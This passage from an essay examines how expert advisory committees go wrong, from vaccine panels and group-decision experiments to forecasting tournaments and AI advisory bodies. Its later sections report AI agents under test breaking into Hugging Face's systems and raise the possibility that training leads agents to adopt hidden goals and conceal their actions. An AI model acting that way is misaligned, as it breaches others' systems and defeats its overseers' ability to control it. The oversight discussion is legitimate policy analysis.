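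Krimsky and Schwab did not try to show that these interests affected the report. The panel's findings only partly suited the industry. It concluded that engineered crops were as safe to eat as others, but found no sign that they had made American yields rise faster. In April 2017 the Academies decided to start noting members' potential financial conflicts in their reports, according to a *Chronicle of Higher Education* article reposted by the campaign site GMWatch. The crops panel denied that complaints about its members had prompted the change.

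### Covid-19 boosters

Governments can also influence advice by choosing when to ask for it. In the United States, an FDA committee considers whether a vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommended making the swine flu vaccine in 1976, then advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive each vaccine.

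In August 2021 the White House announced that Americans could expect Covid-19 boosters from 20 September, before the advisory committees of either the FDA or the CDC had considered them. On 17 September the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 2 against a Pfizer booster for everyone aged 16 and over, then unanimously in favour of one for people aged 65 or older or at high risk. The following week the CDC's advisory committee, ACIP, voted 9 to 6 against offering boosters to people whose jobs exposed them to the virus. The CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, overruled that vote. In November the FDA authorised boosters for all adults without asking its committee again.

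Committee members who vote against what the White House has announced are clearly not captured. But the FDA avoided a second refusal by not asking them, and a count of agreements and disagreements does not include that decision. The agency had also acted without convening a committee in March 2020, when it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 patients. It revoked the authorisation within three months.

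The advisers' September vote was reasonable on the evidence they had. They had been asked about an earlier variant, and at the time a third dose offered healthy young people little extra protection against severe illness, while the vaccine occasionally caused heart inflammation in young men. The FDA's November decision looks wiser in hindsight because the Omicron variant reached the United States less than two weeks later, and boosters restored much of the protection that Omicron had eroded.

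### Replacing a whole committee

In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist before he took office, dismissed all 17 members of ACIP and chose their replacements. He said conflicts of interest plagued the committee, but researchers reported in *JAMA* that August that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from more than 40 per cent in 2000 to about 5 per cent in 2024. He also argued that the previous administration had appointed every member, so the new one could not have chosen a majority until 2028. That is true, but members serve fixed, overlapping terms partly to stop each administration from choosing its own advisers.

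In September 2025 the new members voted against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*). In December they voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. The CDC adopted both recommendations. The committee and the government therefore agreed very closely, which is to be expected when the person receiving the advice has picked all of the advisers.

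Not every vote was necessarily wrong. The combined vaccine causes slightly more fever-related seizures in toddlers than separate injections do, and the old committee had also preferred separate injections for the first dose. On hepatitis B, the new members could cite Denmark, which vaccinates only the newborns of infected mothers. But American hospitals miss some infected mothers, and about nine in ten babies infected at birth carry the virus for life. The liver disease it causes may take decades to appear, so a lack of early cases would provide little reassurance, as with mad cow disease.

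Medical societies sued, and on 16 March 2026 federal judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken the law requiring federal advisory committees to be balanced, and that he had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 appointees, set aside the committee's votes and stopped a CDC plan to cut the number of routine childhood vaccines. The government appealed only against the block on the appointees. At a hearing in October, the chief judge of the appeals court said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

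By then the committee had cancelled two meetings and had not met since the ruling. The government argued that any new members would also need the court's approval. In June the health department issued a new charter that narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines. Critics quoted in CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* fear that Kennedy could use the charter to limit access to vaccines further. The department is taking nominations for new members until 31 December.

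Meanwhile, some of the committee's work is going undone. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), published by a society that joined the lawsuit, lists decisions on an extra early measles dose during the current outbreak and on what a federal programme for children will cover. Walensky, who had overruled the committee in 2021, made the complaint. Medical societies now publish their own recommendations, but they can't decide what the federal programme pays for.

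The balance rule that Murphy enforced applies only to formal advisory committees. In 2025 the FDA also held five "expert panels", which its officials told GAO fall outside the law that sets this rule. One, in July, discussed hormone treatment for the menopause, and critics complained that most of its members already favoured the treatment. In November the FDA announced that it would remove the most prominent warnings from these drugs. Many menopause specialists had wanted that change for years, so the panel may have been right about the risk, but its members' agreement was weak evidence that it was.

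## Experiments and scored forecasts: how groups of experts go wrong

Even a balanced committee can go wrong, and its votes and minutes rarely show why. To find out, psychologists have run experiments in which they control what each group member knows and observe how the group uses that information.

### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three experts have to decide whether a new food preservative is dangerous. Of eleven equally important facts, seven point to danger (D1 to D7) and four are reassuring (R1 to R4). All three experts know the reassuring facts, but most of the worrying ones come from one specialist's own field.

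| Member | Worrying facts | Reassuring facts | Opinion before the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologist | D1, D2, D3 | R1 to R4 | Safe, 4 to 3 |
| Epidemiologist | D1, D4, D5 | R1 to R4 | Safe, 4 to 3 |
| Food chemist | D1, D6, D7 | R1 to R4 | Safe, 4 to 3 |
| All three together | D1 to D7 | R1 to R4 | Dangerous, 7 to 4 |

If the three members told each other everything, they would all change their minds. But suppose each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know then comes up 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact that only one knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. On average, each member hears 1.2 of the four new worrying facts that the others hold. That leaves them with about four facts on each side, and so with little reason to change their opinion.

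*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) uses a distribution like this one to explain an experiment with students. Groups of four had to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member had read everything, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose the best candidate. In 38 other groups, each member read only two of his eight good points, although the four members had all eight between them. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose him.

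Discussion made the students' choices slightly worse. In one version, 61 per cent of students preferred a weaker candidate before the discussion and 75 per cent did afterwards, even though the experimenters had warned them that other members might have different information. In 52 of the 56 groups, the chosen candidate had the most support at the start or was tied for it. All seven of the badly informed groups that chose the best candidate had at least two members who already favoured him.

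Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Meeting online instead of in person made no difference.

Groups decide better when members share facts that the others don't have. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they decided. Sharing facts doesn't always lead to the right decision, because people judge a new fact partly by whether it fits what they already think. Later experiments suggest that almost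 half of groups would still fail if every relevant fact came out. *Motivated information processing in group decision making* (Toma and Vasiljevic, 2012) questions the usual assumption that members are trying to help each other, since a member who wants a particular outcome may keep a fact back.

The remedies tested so far are partial. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues had group members act as advocates for the options. These groups brought up more unshared facts, but also more shared ones. Groups with an appointed devil's advocate have made better decisions than groups left to talk freely, but with more bad feeling. Real disagreement also seems to help. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups whose members arrived with different preferences solved hidden profiles more often, even when nobody arrived preferring the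 right option. Stasser and Titus had expected the same result in 1985 but didn't find it.

### Pressure to agree, and the order of speaking

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth. Alone, they almost never made a mistake. Asch then seated each student with a group of his assistants who all gave the same wrong answer aloud, and the students went along with it about a third of the time. Swiss researchers got nearly the same result in 2023. Conformity fell by about two-thirds when students wrote their answers in private, and it also fell steeply when one other person gave the right answer. When President Ford asked scientists for a show of hands in 1976, they had no such ally because officials had not invited Russell Alexander.

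Speaking in turn can mislead a group even if nobody feels pressure to agree. Suppose a committee of eleven must answer yes or no, and each member's own reading of the evidence is right two times in three. If all eleven write down their votes privately, the majority is wrong 12 per cent of the time. If they vote aloud in turn, the first two will both be wrong one time in nine. The third member should then follow them whatever she thinks, because two opinions outweigh one, and so should everyone after her. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the next two are in the same position. The committee ends up wrong about 20 per cent of the time because, although everyone votes sensibly, most of what the later members know goes unused.

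The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced chains like this in 1997 with students who guessed, one after another, which of two urns a set of coloured balls came from. There is also evidence from real committees at the FDA, which polled its advisers aloud, one by one, until it changed to simultaneous voting in 2007. Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord estimated from the old votes that about half of the advisers were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that advisers did so in about 9 per cent of votes. These estimates depend on a statistical model of the advisers' private beliefs, which nobody observed.

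### Private estimates, Delphi and Cooke's method

A committee can avoid some of this by collecting everyone's estimate before anyone speaks. In a 2011 experiment in Zurich, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and showed some of them the others' answers between rounds. Those students' answers became more alike but no more accurate, and the students became more confident. Discussion can still help after people have made their own estimates. In Buenos Aires, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues had 5,180 people answer general-knowledge questions alone and then agree on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. This is a reason to ask several small committees separately, which governments rarely do.

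Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s so that experts could exchange arguments without social pressure. The experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. An organiser sends them a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and they revise their own. After two or more rounds, the median becomes the group's answer. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360.

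Nobody knows whether 167 to 360 was closer to the truth, and this is the main difficulty with Delphi. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments that could be scored. Delphi did better than averaging people's first estimates in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. It did better than ordinary discussion in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. Most of the participants, though, were students answering questions with known answers. An earlier reviewer, Fred Woudenberg, found no good evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods, and thought that its participants converged mainly because they felt pressure to conform. Showing people the median may put the same pressure on them as Asch's assistants did.

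In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, proposed testing the experts instead. Each expert gives a low, middle and high estimate for about ten questions from their own field whose answers only the organiser knows. The true value should fall between the low and high estimates nine times in ten. A well-calibrated expert would miss on five questions out of ten only about once in 600 tries, so Cooke's method gives almost no weight, or none, to an expert who misses that many. Among those who pass, it gives more weight to people with narrower ranges. The organiser then uses these weights to combine the experts' estimates on questions that nobody can check yet.

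In 33 studies since 2006, about 70 per cent of the 320 experts fell short of the usual statistical standard for calibration. Abigail Colson and Cooke then set the experts' weights using some of the test questions and scored the weighted combination on the rest. It beat a plain average of all the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. In an earlier check, Robert Clemen had left out one question at a time and found that the weighted combination won in only 9 of 14 studies. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against his method, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong.

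The weights usually seem to help a little on questions like the test questions. It is harder to say whether they help on the question a government cares about. A volcanologist can be tested on past eruptions, but nobody can write ten good test questions about a technology that has no history. The method has been most useful for quantities that committees would otherwise leave out. In 2019 a team that included Cooke used it with 22 specialists to estimate a range for how far melting ice sheets could raise the sea, after the IPCC had left part of that contribution out of its 2007 projections. Cooke's method and Delphi also record how far the experts differ, which SAGE's consensus minutes did not.

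### Keeping score of experts

Few experts get Cooke's kind of test in public. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, gave one to 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Between the mid-1980s and 2003 he collected about 82,000 of their probability estimates, mostly on questions with three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends. Specialists did hardly better in their own field than other well-informed people. Events that the experts called impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who combined several, and famous experts did worse than obscure ones.

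Tetlock later found people who do much better. In a tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011, his team recruited thousands of volunteers and scored them on hundreds of questions about world events. The most accurate 2 per cent, whom the team called *superforecasters*, stayed accurate in later years. Tetlock reports that forecasters working in teams were 23 per cent more accurate than those working alone, so groups don't always go wrong. His teams shared information and argued, but nobody had to endorse a common answer, and everyone was scored.

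Most of those questions had answers within about a year. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that ordinary tournaments work poorly for the largest dangers because the stakes are extreme, feedback is slow and good stand-ins for the distant outcome are hard to find. That year the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried a new design in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

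### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise them. Superforecasters and experts later worked together. Many participants spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

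The institute paid participants for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. For questions about the distant future, it paid them to predict what other participants would say. This *reciprocal scoring* gives people a reason to think hard, but it can't reward someone who is right when everyone else is wrong. People who did well at it tended to give lower estimates of danger. But Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters scored higher mainly by predicting the answers of other superforecasters, and that they are a small social group who often talk to each other.

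In Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts gave a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction, and the superforecasters 0.38 per cent. The tournament offered prizes for persuading others, but hardly anyone changed their forecast.

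Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody is likely to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed practical problems. They said that replies often took more than a week, by which time one of them had forgotten the subject, and that most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. According to another commenter, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

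The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to knowledge. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about human extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. Nobody seems to have run that comparison on the experts.

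The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. It reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point. The two groups mostly agreed about the next few years, so evidence from those years couldn't do much to settle the argument.

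### What the scores showed in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the worst misses were about AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
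| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four surprises weren't separate, since one mistake about how fast language models would improve is enough to produce all of them. The table therefore counts as a little more than one test. Treating the surprises as independent would imply that the superforecasters gave the whole set a chance of 3 in 100,000 and the experts 1 in 500, which makes both groups look more wrong than they were. The table is still evidence that the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters, and that both groups expected progress to be slower than it was.

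Both groups were far too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

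Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Much as in Tetlock's first study, individuals in neither group did better than predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the trend prediction. Part of the reason is that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

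The most important result for the dispute about extinction is that people who forecast accurately in the short run were no more or less worried about long-run risk than those who didn't. This makes it hard to justify treating the tournament's long-run figures as a "gold standard", as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* does for biological catastrophes. They may be the most careful estimates anyone has, but nobody yet knows whether they are accurate.

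### Forecasts of AI, and 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked 339 of them how likely it was that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. The median answer was 60 per cent by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives a median of about 20 per cent by 2030 for both experts and superforecasters.

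OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, ten months after the panel's results came out. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers unproved since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

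The panel's forecast is partly excusable because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the institute, noticed this and gave 2 per cent for 2027 but 40 per cent for 2030. A proof from 2026 can still count before 2030, so the panel's 20 per cent was too low.

Mayland said that his forecast depended most on how much he believed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. A rival solved one about twenty months later. Hassabis had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, but his estimate was much closer than the median forecast of a panel chosen for its breadth. In this case the people with a conflict of interest also knew the most about the work.

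The panel's dates for more general AI now look doubtful as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defining it as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80 per cent chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

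AI's mathematical results in 2026 don't refute those dates, because proving theorems is far from doing every office job. But the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, also asked experts to forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, already close to the year-end forecast. The forecasters had underestimated the speed of progress in 2022 and 2025, as JASON did in 2017. The 2050 date should probably be earlier, though the record doesn't show by how much.

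The wording also needs care, because a forecast of what panelists will agree on is a forecast of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded how it reported the result of a similar question after criticism, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### How much of this applies to real committees

The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment spent part of an afternoon on a choice that affected nobody. A National Academies panel works for months, its staff circulate papers, and outside reviewers read the draft, so a fact that only one member knows has many more chances to reach the others. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* warns that laboratory groups usually get more information than real groups would, and that the results may not apply to real groups.

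Professionals make these mistakes too. James Larson and colleagues gave each member of three-person hospital teams, made up of two doctors and a medical student, a different version of a patient's interview. The teams talked more about what all three had heard than about what only one had, and they got the diagnosis wrong more often when only one person had the vital clue. These experiments are probably a fair model of committees that meet briefly and under pressure, such as the vaccine advisers in March 1976 or the participants at Asilomar on the last morning, but they are a poor model of a two-year study.

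Forecasting tournaments also differ from committees in the kind of question they handle. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions are clear-cut, while real problems are messy. Somebody has to decide what to ask before anyone can forecast it, and several of the worst failures in the record happened at that stage. The Academies' ozone panels could have given perfectly calibrated estimates of the reactions they had thought of and still missed the Antarctic hole. Forecasters also don't have to explain the mechanism behind a risk, which ministers usually want to know.

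Most of the meetings that went wrong had time for the quickest of the tested remedies, which is for members to write down their odds privately. The 1976 vaccine committee, for example, could have done this on slips of paper in about five minutes.

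## Advisory bodies on artificial intelligence: their first judgments and their design

The main panels that now advise governments on AI have not taken up that remedy either. They are new, and most of their judgments are too recent to check. Their design is easier to examine, because rules already determine who appoints the members, what information they may see and whether anyone has to respond to their advice.

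### Panels that advise governments

The oldest of these bodies is the group that writes the International AI Safety Report. Governments asked for the report at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop deep learning, chairs the group. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, which came out on 29 January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers who commented on drafts, but Bengio and his writers decided what went in. Because the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication, they issued short updates in October and November 2025. The second edition came out in February 2026, but the United States declined to back it.

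The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The following February, it approved 40 members from the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Its next annual report is due for their second meeting, in New York in May 2027, and the panel writes short briefs on urgent matters in between.

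Only the European Union's panel helps enforce a law. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members, who serve two-year terms, on 1 June. At least four-fifths must come from the EU and its close neighbours, and no country may have more than three, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The law requires members to be independent of every AI developer. They can send the Commission's AI Office a *qualified alert*, a formal warning that a model may pose a serious risk across the Union, and can ask the Commission to demand information from the developer. The Commission may then investigate and can eventually take the model off the market.

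### Councils that did not last

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight members to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met, so it left no judgments to assess. The episode does show that a council has little protection when its sponsor can dissolve it at will.

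American federal bodies have been only somewhat more durable. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board with 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The board produced one set of voluntary guidelines. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, which ended the board. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, a testing office rather than a committee, survived, but the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. President Trump also re-established the council that advises presidents on science and made David Sacks, an investor and then his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, one of its chairs.

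Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and it closed on schedule in 2021. Its chair, former Google head Eric Schmidt, kept investing in AI companies while he served. The commission judged that the United States was unprepared to compete with China and urged it to spend $32 billion a year on non-military AI research by 2026. Congress wrote many of its proposals into defence bills, but research funding never came close to that amount. Schmidt stood to gain from the advice, though many people with nothing to gain agreed with it.

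### Assessors inside the companies

None of the panels can inspect a laboratory on its own authority. That became a pressing problem in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research, a former non-profit, now a company, that studies deception by AI systems, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble began much earlier in development. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

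Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving such access to staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees use company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

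A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Each has a narrower task:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, another non-profit, has six weeks to review the company's own tests of whether its models deceive or manipulate people.
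- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor training.

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has fallen short of the pledge its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because the main readers of its work will be OpenAI's own researchers. Both criticisms are fair. Transluce expects broader access in 2027, however, so the terms may improve.

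| Body | Who chooses it | What it may see | Who must reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair, with advisers from governments | Published research | Nobody |
| UN panel | The General Assembly | Mostly published research | Nobody, though governments discuss its reports |
| EU panel | The European Commission | Published research, and what the Commission agrees to request from developers | The Commission may act on an alert |
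| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal tools and data | No public duty |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed models, records and staff | No public duty |

### The January 2025 report after nearly two years

Some statements by Bengio's group can now be checked against later events. The first edition of its report said that, by general agreement, AI systems could not yet carry out long projects independently, such as several days of programming or research. That was right in January 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours and solved it. The statement described AI at the time and was not a forecast, but a minister who relied on it for two years would have been badly out of date.

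The experts forecast that, if trends continued, some models would use about 100 times as much computation for training by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023 had. Those 2023 models probably took between 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the forecast implied 2 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, according to the company's chief science officer, which is at most five times the 2023 figure. Other developers may have used far more computation, so the forecast could still prove right for "some" models. But anyone who used computing power as a gauge of danger would have expected Anthropic's models to improve more slowly than they did. The experts had also named better algorithms as a source of progress, and algorithms mattered more than the computing forecast suggested.

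The third statement concerned *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The experts reported broad consensus that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it. They reported disagreement about the next several years. Some experts called loss of control implausible, some called it likely, and others gave it a modest chance.

Twenty months later, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the Hugging Face breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In it, Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. People stopped the agents, so the breach was not the disaster that the 2025 experts had in mind, and their consensus was not a false reassurance. But the breach does suggest that the reassuring half of their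 statement soon became outdated.

Three statements are too few to judge a long report by, and others might look better or worse. In these three, the experts described the present well but said little about the future that could prove wrong. They thought progress might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Charney's climate panel also gave a wide range in 1979, but it named 3°C as the most probable value, so people can still check its estimate.

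The UN panel has made one statement that will be easy to check. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. METR measures this by how long the tasks take a human expert, and AI had reached about 3.1 hours by May 2026. If the panel is right and meant this measure, the figure should reach 10 to 25 hours by May 2027, when the next report is due.

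### Odds and dissent

The 2025 statement on loss of control reports that some experts thought it likely, but not whether they were a twentieth of the group or nearly half. This is more candid than SAGE's early minutes, which left out minority views altogether, but less useful than an FDA committee's vote of 12 to 8, which shows the size of the minority.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors who disagree strongly. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have both warned that AI could end in catastrophe, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. The experiments on hidden profiles suggest that such a mixture helps a group find the right answer. But governments most need to know how far apart these people are, and on what, and a text that everyone can accept tends to blur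 this. Bengio could get this information by asking each contributor for a private probability on ten questions and publishing the spread without names.

The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach also gives two explanations without estimating how likely each is. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Better security would address the first and is cheap, while the second could justify slowing down training, which would cost companies billions. Both may be true to some degree. The panel neither turns the graver explanation into a prediction of disaster nor treats uncertainty as a sign of safety, as officials did with the Southwood report on mad cow disease. But without even a rough probability, a minister has no way to decide how much to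 spend on addressing the graver explanation.

A committee that agrees on a definition can also settle a question without anyone noticing that it was open. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the definition of AI in the July report, which the panel's 40 members agreed on. He traces official definitions since 2019 and finds that they mention the people who design and train the systems less and less. He credits the panel with writing on page 38 that decisions about design and deployment are the main causes of harm, which weakens the charge that its members ignored human responsibility. His better point is that lawmakers copy definitions far more often than passages like that one.

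Bengio chairs one panel and co-chairs the other, and both draw on much the same published research. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than people are likely to assume. A government that wants a second opinion on either panel's findings will need to consult a more independent source.

### Where the expertise sits

A committee reviewing a drug can usually find a good doctor who has never worked for the manufacturer. But many of the people who best understand the most advanced AI models work for or own shares in the companies that develop them, and much of what they know is secret. Two earlier cases illustrate the risk of leaving such people out. The average expertise of FDA committee members fell when Congress made it harder for experts with conflicts of interest to serve. JASON's 2016 study of AI, which had almost no briefers from companies, missed where deep learning was heading.

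The EU's rule keeps developers' staff off its panel. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators also exclude anyone who holds shares in the company they evaluate. Both rules are sensible, provided that the panels still question company staff as witnesses, who can describe what is happening inside a company without voting on what it means.

Money may not be the main danger with embedded assessors. METR says it takes no payment from Anthropic, though the company gave it free use of its models, and Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

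OpenAI chooses its assessor. It must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. At FDA meetings, too, the clearest signs of bias were among the public speakers, some of whom companies had picked. A company can get a friendly assessor without bribing anyone, by inviting one whose views it already likes and, the next year, not inviting a critic.

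SE Gyges (2026) answers the question *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have to step aside. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time.

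The facts are not in dispute, and the criticism describes METR's formal power correctly. But METR's published reviews are some evidence that the ties haven't softened its judgments. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, which a captured reviewer would probably not have done. One of its objections was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

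It is hard to say in which direction capture would bias METR's findings. A finding that Anthropic's models are improving unusually fast may alarm the public, but it could please investors as the company prepares to sell shares. Some staff at METR and Anthropic also share a long-standing worry about powerful AI, so their ties could lead them to exaggerate the danger as easily as to play it down.

### Seeing the evidence without being able to show it

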